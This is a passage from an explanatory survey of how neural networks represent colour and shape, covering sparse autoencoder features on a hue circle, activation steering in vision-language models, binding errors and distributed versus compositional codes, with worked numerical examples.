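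Total activation is lower with the constant at the centre and n features spread evenly round the circle. The autoencoder then reconstructs each hue using only the features on either side of it. For three or more features, the average total activation for an exact reconstruction is (n/π) tan(π/n).

| Features | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 2, used as coordinates | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
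| 6 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.02 |

Every extra feature lowers the penalty, so the loss favours dividing the circle into narrow patches. With four features, a researcher might find red, yellow, green and blue and think of Hering's four basic colours, but twelve features would split the same layer into narrower ranges of hue. Dorrell proves more generally that as an autoencoder gets wider, it divides the data more finely, until every direction that occurs in the data has its own feature.

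The benefit of adding hue features shrinks quickly, though, and a real autoencoder must also represent edges, fur and faces. The number of hue features presumably settles where another one would help less than a feature for something else. That number depends on the autoencoder's size and how common each colour is, as well as on the network.

### Six colour features and a red patch

Suppose an autoencoder has six features 60 degrees apart: red at 0 degrees, then yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the input is pure red, (1, 0). The input's inner products with the feature directions are 1 for red, 0.5 for yellow and magenta, -0.5 for green and blue, and -1 for cyan.

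If ReLU removes the negative values, red stays on with an activation of 1, and yellow and magenta stay on with 0.5 each. The decoder then rebuilds a vector of length 1.5 instead of 1, because yellow and magenta each add 0.5 × cos 60°, or 0.25, in the direction of red, while their sideways parts cancel. Sparse inference, which searches for the accurate code with the least total activation, uses the red feature alone. Subtracting a threshold of 0.5 from each activation also leaves only red on, but it lowers red's activation to 0.5, so the rebuilt red is half as strong as it should be.

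| Encoder | Red | Yellow | Magenta | Length of rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products and ReLU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights doubled, threshold of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparse inference, very small λ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the reconstruction of pure red but creates errors for other colours. A red half as vivid gives 2 × 0.5 - 1 = 0, so the red feature doesn't activate. A hue halfway between red and yellow activates both features at 0.73, and the rebuilt vector has length 1.27 instead of 1.

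Costa and colleagues explain that a single pass is guaranteed to find the right features only when their directions are nearly at right angles, but neighbouring hues here have a cosine of 0.5. Their alternative, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, picks the best-matching feature, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. For pure red, it would stop after one feature.

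The choice of encoder also changes how similar the colours appear. The table below gives the cosine similarity between two of the six hues, first for the layer's vectors and then for the lists of feature activations.

| Angle between hues | Layer's vectors | Inner products and ReLU | Sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 120° | -0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 180° | -1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither set of activations shows that red and cyan are opposites, and those from sparse inference also do not show that red and yellow are similar. The decoder directions preserve both relations, as they have the same cosine similarities as the layer's vectors.

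The encoder can also affect whether two colour features exclude each other. In the earlier example of a pure yellow input, the plain ReLU encoder activates both the red and green features, but sparse inference does not activate both. A researcher who never saw the two features active together might conclude that the network contrasts red and green, when only the encoder had separated them.

The penalty can even make a colour's feature stay off for some shades of that colour. Suppose a layer represents ordinary red as r and crimson as r + c, where r and c have length 1 and are at right angles. With separate features for "red" and "extra crimson", a crimson patch needs a total activation of 2. A single crimson feature pointing along r + c needs only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a crimson feature and a red feature that stays off for crimson. Researchers call this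 feature absorption, and Dorrell proves that an optimal code never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. The two decoder directions still have a cosine of 0.71, so here too the similarity between the colours appears in the directions rather than the activations.

### Every encoder presupposes a geometry

The encoder also limits which colours can have a feature of their own. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder works well only for concepts arranged in a particular way. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and need about the same number of features.

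Grey is hard to isolate by either a flat boundary or an angle. It lies at the centre of the hue circle, so any flat boundary in that plane with grey on its active side also has more than half of the hues on that side. The centre also has no angle. A missing grey feature therefore would not show that the network ignores grey. A layer that represented saturation in another dimension would avoid the problem.

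Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, for such cases. It compares the input with landmark points and activates the features whose landmarks are closest, so it could place a landmark at grey. They tested SpaDE and other designs on clusters of points in a plane and scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out one cluster. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, ReLU and JumpReLU features scored at most 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. SpaDE also had the most specific features for ten object classes in DINOv2.

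But SpaDE has both similarity structure and competition built in. It groups inputs by distance, and its activations always add up to 1. If the red feature rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the other features together must fall from 0.8 to 0.1. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, which suits a set of colours but not a colour and a shape that belong to the same object.

### Allowing negative features

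Another remedy is to let features take negative values. Zhu and colleagues keep the k feature values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. In one of their examples, a single feature was positive for sentences containing "man" and negative for the same sentences with "woman". Across four language models, their method generally reconstructed the model's activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU did.

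A later paper, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), did not reproduce the improvement. Signed features gave worse reconstructions than TopK in both the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Pythia-160M, and the paper suggests that differences in training might explain the conflicting results. Better reconstruction would be weak evidence for signed axes anyway, because each signed feature covers two directions, which gives the same number of features about twice the capacity. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a version of signed features with learned thresholds on both sides of zero, which also avoids splitting one direction into two mutually exclusive features.

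An autoencoder with signed features avoids splitting real opposites into two features, as a non-negative one does, but it can pair hues that are merely across the circle from each other. On the six-colour circle, three signed features are enough to represent every colour, because red at -1 gives cyan, yellow at -1 gives blue, and green at -1 gives magenta. The list of features would then look like an opponent code with three axes, although the layer contains only a circle.

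### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

A group of features can preserve a curved arrangement even if no single feature reveals it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Most of the team works at Goodfire, as does Cammarata.

In shattering, each feature covers its own small region, so moving round a hue circle would activate a red feature, then an orange one, then a yellow one, with hardly any overlap. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features covers the whole arrangement, and their activations act as coordinates, as with the two features whose activations are cos h + 1 and sin h + 1. Dilution falls between these two. Many features cover overlapping regions of different sizes, and several respond to any one hue.

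Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They used six versions of each of eight kinds of geometric object, including circles, spheres and line segments. Every input was a vector with 128 entries, made by adding one point from each of four objects. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on these inputs, using values of k from 3 to 25. Low values of k led to shattering, intermediate values to compact capture, and high values to dilution.

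The best value of k is less clear. Capture scores peaked near 4, but the cleanest groups of features appeared at k between about 8 and 16. With four objects in each input, a k of 4 gives about one active feature per object, and even a circle needs two coordinates. A circle centred on zero also needs at least three non-negative features, unless a constant shifts it, because two features can only reach the wedge between their directions.

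To find which features belong together, the researchers recorded only whether each feature was on (s = 1) or off (s = -1). They fitted an Ising model, a formula from the physics of magnets, which gives each pattern of on and off features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢsᵢ).

The number cᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on. After allowing for the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Compact capture gives mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture.

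The next step groups features by the strength of their couplings, ignoring the sign, so two features that strongly exclude each other end up in the same group. This is close to Johnson's idea that colours form a family by how they differ. Features for red, orange and green would join one group because each rules out the others, whereas a feature for red and one for square would have a coupling near zero.

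The couplings may not put the colours in order, because in a fully shattered circle red excludes orange as well as green. The order comes from the decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that the best way to recover an arrangement was to project the network's activation vectors onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions.

Decoder directions alone were a poor way to find the groups. In a comparison of five measures on only nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three sets, but decoder cosines did not. This makes sense, because two features that serve as coordinates for one circle can be at right angles, just as features for unrelated things can.

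This study's results on trained networks all come from a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. For colour, the researchers used about 900 prompts containing hex codes, which write RGB values as text, so the model had no visual input. Its vectors formed a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it. All five types of autoencoder needed many more features than the arrangements had dimensions, which indicates dilution. The grouping method recovered colours and temperatures without labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature arrangement. In a list of features, the two would look like simple opposites, with no sign of the mild temperatures between them.

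Vision models may also dilute their hue circles, but these experiments do not show it.

### Curve and colour features in vision models

The clearest results for shape concern curves. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found features that closely matched the network's known curve neurons, and others for curve orientations that no known neuron detected. The layer must already have contained information about those orientations, probably because a curve at one of them weakly excites the neurons tuned to neighbouring orientations. But a sparse autoencoder tends to fill gaps in any ring of directions, so the new features don't show that the network treats those orientations as separate units.

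Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each curve and a third that responded to both. In autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. The double-curve feature may have been a mistake that the higher penalty corrected. But the two curves may instead share a real component in the layer. In that case, as in the arithmetic of crimson and red, a higher penalty would merge the shared component into the single-curve features, and the list of features would omit a grouping that the network has.

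Gorton's autoencoders also found colour features. They split one uninterpretable neuron in an early layer into features for brightness gradients, striped patterns and colour contrast between neighbouring parts of the image.

The largest survey is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, presented in 2025 by Kim, Kim and colleagues. They labelled 200 features per layer in a standard vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in total. In the standard transformer, features for colours and lines were common in early layers, while features for objects and their parts became more prominent later. In a blind comparison, people found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

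In the second layer, Kim and colleagues found curve features that each responded to a particular angle and together covered the full circle. Transformers and convolutional networks therefore appear to represent curves in a similar way. The evidence is stronger for InceptionV1 because its individual neurons are tuned to different angles. In the transformer, the autoencoder could have produced the same features even if the model represented angle with two continuous coordinates.

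Some early shape features also depend on how the transformer divides the image into patches. One feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner lined up with the patch grid, not when it was split between patches. Shifting a shape by a few pixels could therefore change which features it activates.

*IRIS* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how many units in a vision transformer are selective for orientation, because raw neurons mix orientation with other properties. This is reasonable, but the autoencoder can itself add selectivity. A small autoencoder would divide the circle of orientations into a few broadly tuned features, while a large one would divide the same circle into many narrowly tuned ones.

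A feature can also group images by association, even when they share neither a colour nor a shape. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A feature that responds to red things therefore needs testing on plain red patches before anyone treats it as a feature for red.

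### What a feature list can support

A list of features that someone has checked on controlled images is enough to show that a layer holds information about red or about upward curves, but not to show how colours or shapes relate to one another.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The layer registers red | One feature, tested on controlled images |
| Red is more like orange than like green | Decoder directions of all three features |
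| Red and green features exclude each other | Joint activity, checked with several encoders |
| Hues form a circle | The hue features regrouped, and the layer's vectors projected onto their space |
| Red and green lie on one axis | The same, with pale reds, greys and pale greens in between |

When each colour has several features, the measured similarity between two colours can depend on which features are compared. For example, if one red feature responds to crimson and another to brick red, red's cosine similarity with orange depends on which of them the researcher picks. Regrouping avoids this choice by using the space that all the colour features span together.

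The claim that features such as red and green exclude each other is the easiest to get wrong, because sparse autoencoders favour codes with few active features. Finding that red and green features are never active together under TopK, ReLU and matching pursuit would be better evidence than finding it under only one, but all three methods share this bias. Finding features that are often active together would be more informative, because the bias makes that result less likely.

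Even a perfect red-green line would not show that the network uses it as an opponent axis. The autoencoder puts the dividing point between paired features near the middle of its training data, and that point need not be a zero for the network. To find out whether later layers treat red as the reverse of green, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

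## Changing colour and shape inside a model, and the errors it makes

To test whether a model uses the colour information in a layer's activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's output changes too. Being able to read a colour from the activations is not enough to show that the model uses it. People can judge a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but muffling the noise would not slow the car. Pach and colleagues ran this kind of test on the colours of pictures generated by FLUX. Savietto and colleagues ran it on models that answer questions about pictures, then compared the vectors they had used with the models' mistakes.

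### Steering colour in photographs

Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's vector with another's, a technique called activation steering. They used the three vision-language models whose hue loops they had measured: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To turn red into blue, let a be the concept vector for red and b the one for blue, both of length 1. The researchers replaced the vector h of every image patch with

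h′ = h - (h · a)a + (h · a)b.

The inner product h · a measures how much red the patch's vector contains. The formula subtracts that amount along the red direction and adds it along the blue one. A vivid red patch therefore changes more than a pale one, and a patch with no red stays the same.

They tested this on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, and asked the models to name the main object's colour in one word. They kept the photographs that a model answered correctly and steered each one towards the other five colours, 300 operations in total. Steering succeeded if the model named the new colour.

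| Source of the concept vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes projected onto a few principal components | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class averages (centroids) | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The centroids came from artificial images of single shapes, with one fixed RGB value per colour. They still worked on photographs with shadows and mixed shades, so a model must use much the same direction for a red rose as for a drawn red square. The plain probes mostly failed at steering, although they detected the six colours in new artificial images with 99.6% to 100% accuracy.

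A swap from red to blue would work in a circular code, in an opponent code, or in a network with one neuron per colour, so its success does not show whether a model arranges colours by similarity or by contrast. Side effects on other colours would be more informative. In the two-neuron circular code, cyan is (-1, 0), so h · a is -1 for a cyan patch, and steering red to blue turns that patch yellow, the opposite of blue. With one neuron per colour, the patch would stay cyan. Steering a model on photographs that contain both a red object and a cyan one could therefore show whether it places the two colours at opposite ends of an axis.

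### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Savietto and colleagues think that the plain probes learned shortcuts, meaning directions that separate the colours in the training images but play little part in the model's own computation. Suppose a layer with four neurons outputs (3, 1, 0, 0) for an average red patch and (0, 0, 3, 1) for an average blue one. The first and third neurons respond more strongly, but their outputs also vary with the lighting, whereas those of the second and fourth are steady. Probes for red and blue therefore do best by relying on the second and fourth neurons respectively.

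| Activations of a red patch | Vector |
|---|---|
| Before steering | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| Steered to blue with centroids | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| Steered to blue with probe directions | (3, 0, 0, 1) |

Steering with the probe directions would make both probes classify the patch as blue. But a later layer that gets colour mainly from the strong neurons would still receive a 3 for red and a 0 for blue. A probe can compensate for a weak signal by multiplying it by a large number, but the steering formula moves only as much activation as there is along the probe's direction.

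Shortcuts may be only part of the explanation. The probes were trained on crowded scenes, while the centroids came from single objects, so the images differed as well as the method. Each probe also used the same direction to weight the patches and to detect whether they contained the colour. In a later test with coloured shapes, a simpler probe that averaged all the patches was less accurate on Qwen (88% instead of 99.9%), but steering with it worked 53.5% of the time, while steering with the more accurate probe never worked.

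This also weakens any claim about opposite colours that relies on probes. Probes can give two similar colours opposite directions, as in the earlier example of red and orange, and the steering results suggest that those directions may be largely unrelated to the ones the model uses.

### Colour and shape in one vector

Savietto and colleagues also made concept vectors for 36 objects, combining six colours with six shapes: square, triangle, circle, pentagon, star and heart. Each vector was an average over 81 images showing the object in different places. Two objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than two that shared neither, and it hardly mattered which colour or shape they shared. In Gemma, the cosine similarities formed three separate groups: same colour, same shape, and neither.

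A model would show this pattern if it made each object's vector by adding a colour vector to a shape vector. Suppose all these vectors have length 1, and colour vectors are at right angles to shape vectors. If the six colours are equally far apart, subtracting their mean gives any two a cosine of -0.2, as calculated earlier, and the same is true of the shapes. A red square and a red circle then have a cosine of (1 - 0.2) / 2, or 0.4, and a red square and a blue circle have one of (-0.2 - 0.2) / 2, or -0.2. The results are the same for any other colours.

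This pattern implies little similarity between colours, which is surprising because the same models arrange hues in a graded loop. If red and orange had a cosine of 0.9, a red square and an orange circle would have a cosine of 0.35, almost as high as that of two red objects. The clear gap between Gemma's groups suggests that no two of the six colours were that close. A graded code can look like a set of unrelated labels when the colours are few and well separated.

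Steering whole objects was a stricter test. Each image contained object A, such as a red square, and object C, but not object B. The three objects had different colours and different shapes. After steering from A to B, the model had to answer that B was present, A was absent and C was still present. Steering with centroids succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 35.9% for InternVL and 75.3% for Gemma, while steering with plain probes succeeded in 2% at most. The InternVL figure understates how often individual answers were right, because a model that got each of the three right 71% of the time, independently, would pass only 36% of the tests. C also survived in most of the tests on Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that steering had limited side effects on other colours.

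Steering shape alone in photographs worked much less well. Steering with centroids succeeded in 19.7% of cases for Qwen, 1.1% for InternVL and 25.8% for Gemma. Success also depended on the original shape, and in Qwen it was 86% for stars and 68% for hearts, but at most 3% for squares, circles and triangles. Savietto and colleagues suggest that shape depends more on context than colour does, so vectors from artificial shapes transfer badly to photographs. Models may also infer shape partly from the object's identity. A model that recognises a clock can answer "circle" without using its outline, even after the shape vectors are swapped. Stars and hearts in photographs are probably more often drawn symbols, which look much like the artificial shapes.

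### How separate colour and shape are at each depth

If a network simply adds colour and shape, the colours should be arranged the same way for every shape. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) had already tested this on five older image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet-50. They showed each network 50 objects in 12 hues of equal luminance and saturation. For each object and layer, they made a table of the correlations between the 12 colours' activation patterns, then correlated the tables of different objects.

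In early layers the tables were very similar, so colour and shape were nearly independent. From the middle layers onwards, agreement between objects fell. The order of similarity among colours could therefore differ between, say, a hat and a necklace.

Texture and object category can't fully explain the change, because Taylor and Xu also found it with silhouettes and with plain bars at 12 orientations. It also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in random styles, which removes links between objects and colours, such as bananas and yellow. Networks with random weights showed a much smaller change, so most of it comes from learning to recognise objects.

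These results need not conflict with the clean separation in the 36 vectors. Savietto and colleagues studied newer models and mainly tested whether sharing a feature makes two objects more similar. That can hold even if the order of the colours changes from one shape to another. Researchers could compare the two studies directly by using the 36 vectors to correlate the colour table for squares with the one for hearts. Until then, an arrangement of colours measured on squares, as in the 100-hue experiment, may not apply to other shapes.

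### Similar vectors and mistakes

Savietto and colleagues also tested whether the vectors predict a model's mistakes. In a visual search task, they showed the models artificial images with 2 to 40 distractors and asked whether a target object, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they found the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any distractor's. They grouped the images by this value and measured accuracy in each group.

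| Correlation of accuracy with distractor similarity | Target in the image | Target not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | -0.90 | -0.83 |
| InternVL | -0.90 | -0.88 |
| Gemma | -0.97 | -0.69 |

Accuracy fell as the closest distractor became more similar to the target. The models tended to miss the target when it was present and to report it when it was absent, for example when shown a purple star and a blue heart.

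These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging images into groups removes most of the variation between individual trials, which usually makes a correlation stronger. The cosines also mostly reflect whether two objects share a colour, a shape or neither, so a researcher could predict much of the result without looking inside the model, by checking whether any distractor shared a feature with the target. The vectors would add information if they also predicted accuracy among images whose distractors shared the same number of features with the target.

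In the colour-matching task described earlier, vector similarity predicted the models' confidence better than hue distance did, but it was hardly better at predicting their answers. It identified the chosen colour slightly more often than hue distance for Qwen (74.6% of trials compared with 72.3%) and Gemma (69.6% compared with 67.1%), and slightly less often for InternVL (70.9% compared with 71.6%).

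Both tasks show only correlations, because the researchers did not change any vectors. Distractors with vectors similar to the target's also look similar to it, so the errors could arise at a later stage for a different reason. A causal test would keep the image the same, steer a distractor's vector away from the target's, and check whether accuracy improves.

### Binding errors and the cost of sharing features

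Binding means keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape. A model makes a binding error if it is shown a red circle and a blue square but reports a blue circle and a red square. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. According to Anne Treisman's theory, people avoid such errors by attending to one location at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that vision-language models process all image patches in parallel, with no such step, and may therefore make similar errors.

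Adding colour and shape vectors can cause these errors. Suppose a model represented a scene by adding up the vectors of its objects. A red circle and a blue square would give red + circle + blue + square, and so would a blue circle and a red square. Giving red and blue exactly opposite vectors would not help, because they would cancel and the sum would not record either colour.

A network with a separate direction for each of the 36 coloured shapes would avoid the confusion, but nothing it learned about purple stars would help it recognise purple hearts. Savietto and colleagues therefore see binding errors as a drawback of generalisation.

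A model's vectors can overlap in two ways. The vectors for crimson and scarlet overlap because the colours look alike, which helps the model call both red. The vectors for a red circle and a red square overlap because the objects share a colour, which helps the model recognise red on a new shape. Overlap between similar colours could explain low confidence in colour matching. Binding errors, such as swapping the colours of a circle and a square, depend more on shared features, since they can happen even when the colours look nothing alike.

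### Other explanations of binding errors

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found more evidence that colour and shape combine additively. They took Qwen's vectors for 16 coloured letters (four letters in four colours) and compared the similarities between them with two ideal tables: a compositional one, in which objects that share one feature are partly similar, and a conjunctive one, in which each object is similar only to itself. Qwen's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional table and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

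If sharing one feature counts as half similar, the two ideal tables correlate with each other at 0.63. A perfectly compositional model would then also score 0.63, so even that score is not evidence of a conjunctive code.

During visual search, Qwen attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the images contained more copies of the target, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects stayed accurate. It also attended much less to the distractors. This supports Treisman's idea that handling objects one at a time prevents binding errors, although listing objects also gives the model more computation steps.

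Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, give position a larger role. They studied how an earlier Qwen model completes a caption that describes all but one of the objects in an image. The model first located the object missing from the caption, then used its position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects in the relevant layers, the model output the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

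These position signals were weaker when objects shared features. In grids of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects had few features in common and 59% when they had many. Replacing the weak position signals with average ones from the easier scenes raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. Unlike the search correlations, this is causal evidence that weak position signals produce some of the errors. But Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the signals. Overlapping colour and shape vectors could be the reason, in which case the two explanations describe different stages of the same failure.

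A model may also contain the information about binding but not use it. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the vision transformer DINOv2 images with 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. They estimated how much of the information about which objects were present could be recovered from its activations.

| Activations and probe | Information recovered |
|---|---|
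| Summary vector for the whole image, linear probe | 14.3% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 44.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network as probe | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 92.2% |

The linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond which colours and which shapes were present. A quadratic probe did much better because it can multiply activations. Even a restricted version, which scored "red square" by combining a red measurement with a square measurement, did nearly as well. The summary vector therefore holds some information about which colour belongs to which shape, but a weighted sum can't extract it.

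Patch vectors hold much more of this information, presumably because each covers a small area that often contains only one object. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) provides similar evidence by testing models on a small coloured shape among 10 to 50 distractors, including some that share its colour or its shape. Vision-language models usually receive the patch vectors, so their binding errors probably arise largely in later processing. But Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not use information that a probe can recover, as happened with the colour probes.

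Most of these studies find that shared features make the task harder, but they agree less about where binding fails. None gives a role to opposition between colours. The studies are less independent than they seem, because Declan Campbell co-wrote three of the papers, including the one by Savietto and colleagues.

### Removing red from a small network

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose which direction would represent red, then removed it to see which other colours their networks rebuilt less accurately. The networks were small autoencoders that turned a colour's three RGB values into a vector of length 1 and then rebuilt the colour from that vector. In one version, the vector had four entries, and a training penalty of 1 - z · a pulled the vector z for red towards a = (1, 0, 0, 0). This penalty applied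 only to examples labelled red, about 83 out of 96,064. A second penalty spread the vectors apart, and a third pulled vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

The researchers removed red in two ways. Suppression deleted a vector's component along the red direction, but only if that component was positive. Ablation permanently set the weights into and out of that dimension to zero, which removed both ends of the axis.

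Another version of the network had five dimensions and an extra penalty that pushed all colours off red's axis, while the labelled examples still pulled red towards it. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt colours. The results for the colour wheel come from the researchers' notebook *Experiment 2.4.1*, and those for the reserved axis come from *Experiment 2.10.1*. Rebuilding red as mid-grey would give an error of 0.25.

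| Colour | Hue angle from red | Colour wheel, suppression | Colour wheel, ablation | Reserved axis, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0° | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.385 |
| Orange | 30° | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| Yellow | 60° | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Lime | 90° | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Green | 120° | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 150° | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 180° | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.001 |

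Suppressing red also caused errors in neighbouring colours, although the researchers had labelled only red. Orange's error was 54% of red's, and yellow's was 16%. On a perfect circle, the component along red is the cosine of the hue angle, so if the error grows with the square of that component, orange should have 75% of red's error and yellow 25%. The measured errors were smaller than this, but they still fell steadily with distance from red. Pink and magenta, on the other side of red, had similar errors to orange and yellow.

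In the first network, ablation damaged cyan as badly as red, because cyan lay at the negative end of the same axis. In the network with the reserved axis, cyan was almost unaffected. Both networks had rebuilt every colour almost perfectly before the ablation, so the opposition between red and cyan came from how the first network arranged its colours and was not required by the task.

Orange was still damaged in the network with the reserved axis, so the link between similar colours was harder to remove than the link between opposites. This is partly because orange and red have similar RGB values, and a small, smooth network tends to give similar inputs similar vectors. The results come from the best of 60 training runs for each version. Across runs with the reserved axis, a score for how closely damage followed similarity to red ranged from 0.04 to 0.98, so the extra penalty did not reliably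 confine the damage to red and its neighbours.

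## Distributed codes in which neither kind of grouping can be read off

A network can tell every colour and shape apart without arranging them by similarity or by contrast, and such codes are easy to write down. Trained networks usually show some arrangement, but part of it may come from the choice of axes, a shortage of dimensions or chance in training. Distances alone aren't enough to tell which of these is responsible.

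### Four objects in three codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023) applied Thorpe's examples to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. A smaller version of these examples needs only two colours, two shapes, and neurons that are either on (1) or off (0).

A local code has one neuron for each thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, describe this as the most straightforward scheme. A compositional code has separate neurons for colours and shapes, here in the order red, blue, circle, square. A dense code gives each object an arbitrary pattern of active neurons, so it needs fewer neurons.

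| Object | Local | Compositional | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Blue square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

All three codes identify every object, but their cosine similarities are very different:

| Pair | In common | Local | Compositional | Dense |
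|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | Colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue circle, blue square | Colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Red circle, blue circle | Shape | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red square, blue square | Shape | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Red circle, blue square | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Red square, blue circle | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Only the compositional code reflects shared features. In the dense code, the vectors for the two red objects are at right angles, while those for the red circle and the blue square are close together.

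Like any code with one neuron per colour, though, the compositional code contains no information about how alike the colours are.

A linear probe doesn't easily reveal which code a layer uses. As Olah points out, a probe can find red in a local code even though the code has no feature for red. The probe only has to add up the neurons for the red objects. A probe can also find red in this small dense code. For a pattern (x₁, x₂, x₃), the score 0.5x₁ - 2x₂ - x₃ + 2 is positive for both red objects and negative for both blue ones.

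Training the probe on circles and testing it on squares is more informative. Suppose the probe's weights are the red circle's vector minus the blue circle's. In the compositional code, the red square scores 1 and the blue square -1, which is correct. In the local code, both squares score 0 because the probe has zero weight on their neurons. In the dense code, the red square scores -1 and the blue square 0, so the probe wrongly ranks the blue square as redder.

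Olah argues that Thorpe's examples, which seem to lie on a line from local to distributed, differ in two separate ways: composition, which builds an object from independent features, and superposition. Both draw on the same limited set of activity patterns. Four on-off neurons, for example, have 16 possible patterns, which a network can use for 16 unrelated objects or for four yes-or-no features in every combination, but not for both. *Local versus distributed* (2005) likewise argues that "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* raises the possibility that parts of the cortex contain both highly distributed and highly local codes.

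### Rotating a layer

If researchers rotate all of a layer's vectors together, the distances between colours stay the same but the neurons respond to different things. A rotation is a matrix Q for which

(Qx) · (Qy) = x · y

for any two vectors x and y, so it preserves every length and every cosine.

In the compositional code, for example, the first two neurons give (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for red and (-0.71, 0.71) for blue. The first neuron is now an opponent neuron, positive for red and equally negative for blue, and the second responds equally to both. The original layer had one neuron per colour and no opponent neurons, but both layers have the same table of cosines.

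Representational similarity analysis compares only those tables, so the match would be perfect. Distances therefore can't establish that a layer has opponent neurons. Finding an opponent neuron also doesn't establish that the layer represents red and green as dissimilar. In the earlier two-neuron layer, one neuron was opponent, but red and green had a cosine of 0.8.

Some newer measures do depend on the choice of axes. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) describes one that falls as the rotation angle grows and as the rotation affects more pairs of dimensions. Such a measure can show that two systems share axes, but not what those axes represent.

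### Why a network's own neurons still matter

However, rotating a network's vectors can change what it computes, because the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately. If a ReLU follows the 45-degree rotation, it turns blue's -0.71 into 0. Blue becomes (0, 0.71), red stays at (0.71, 0.71), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. ReLU leaves the vectors in the original code unchanged. This difference favours lining up features with neurons, and researchers call such a preferred set of axes a privileged basis.

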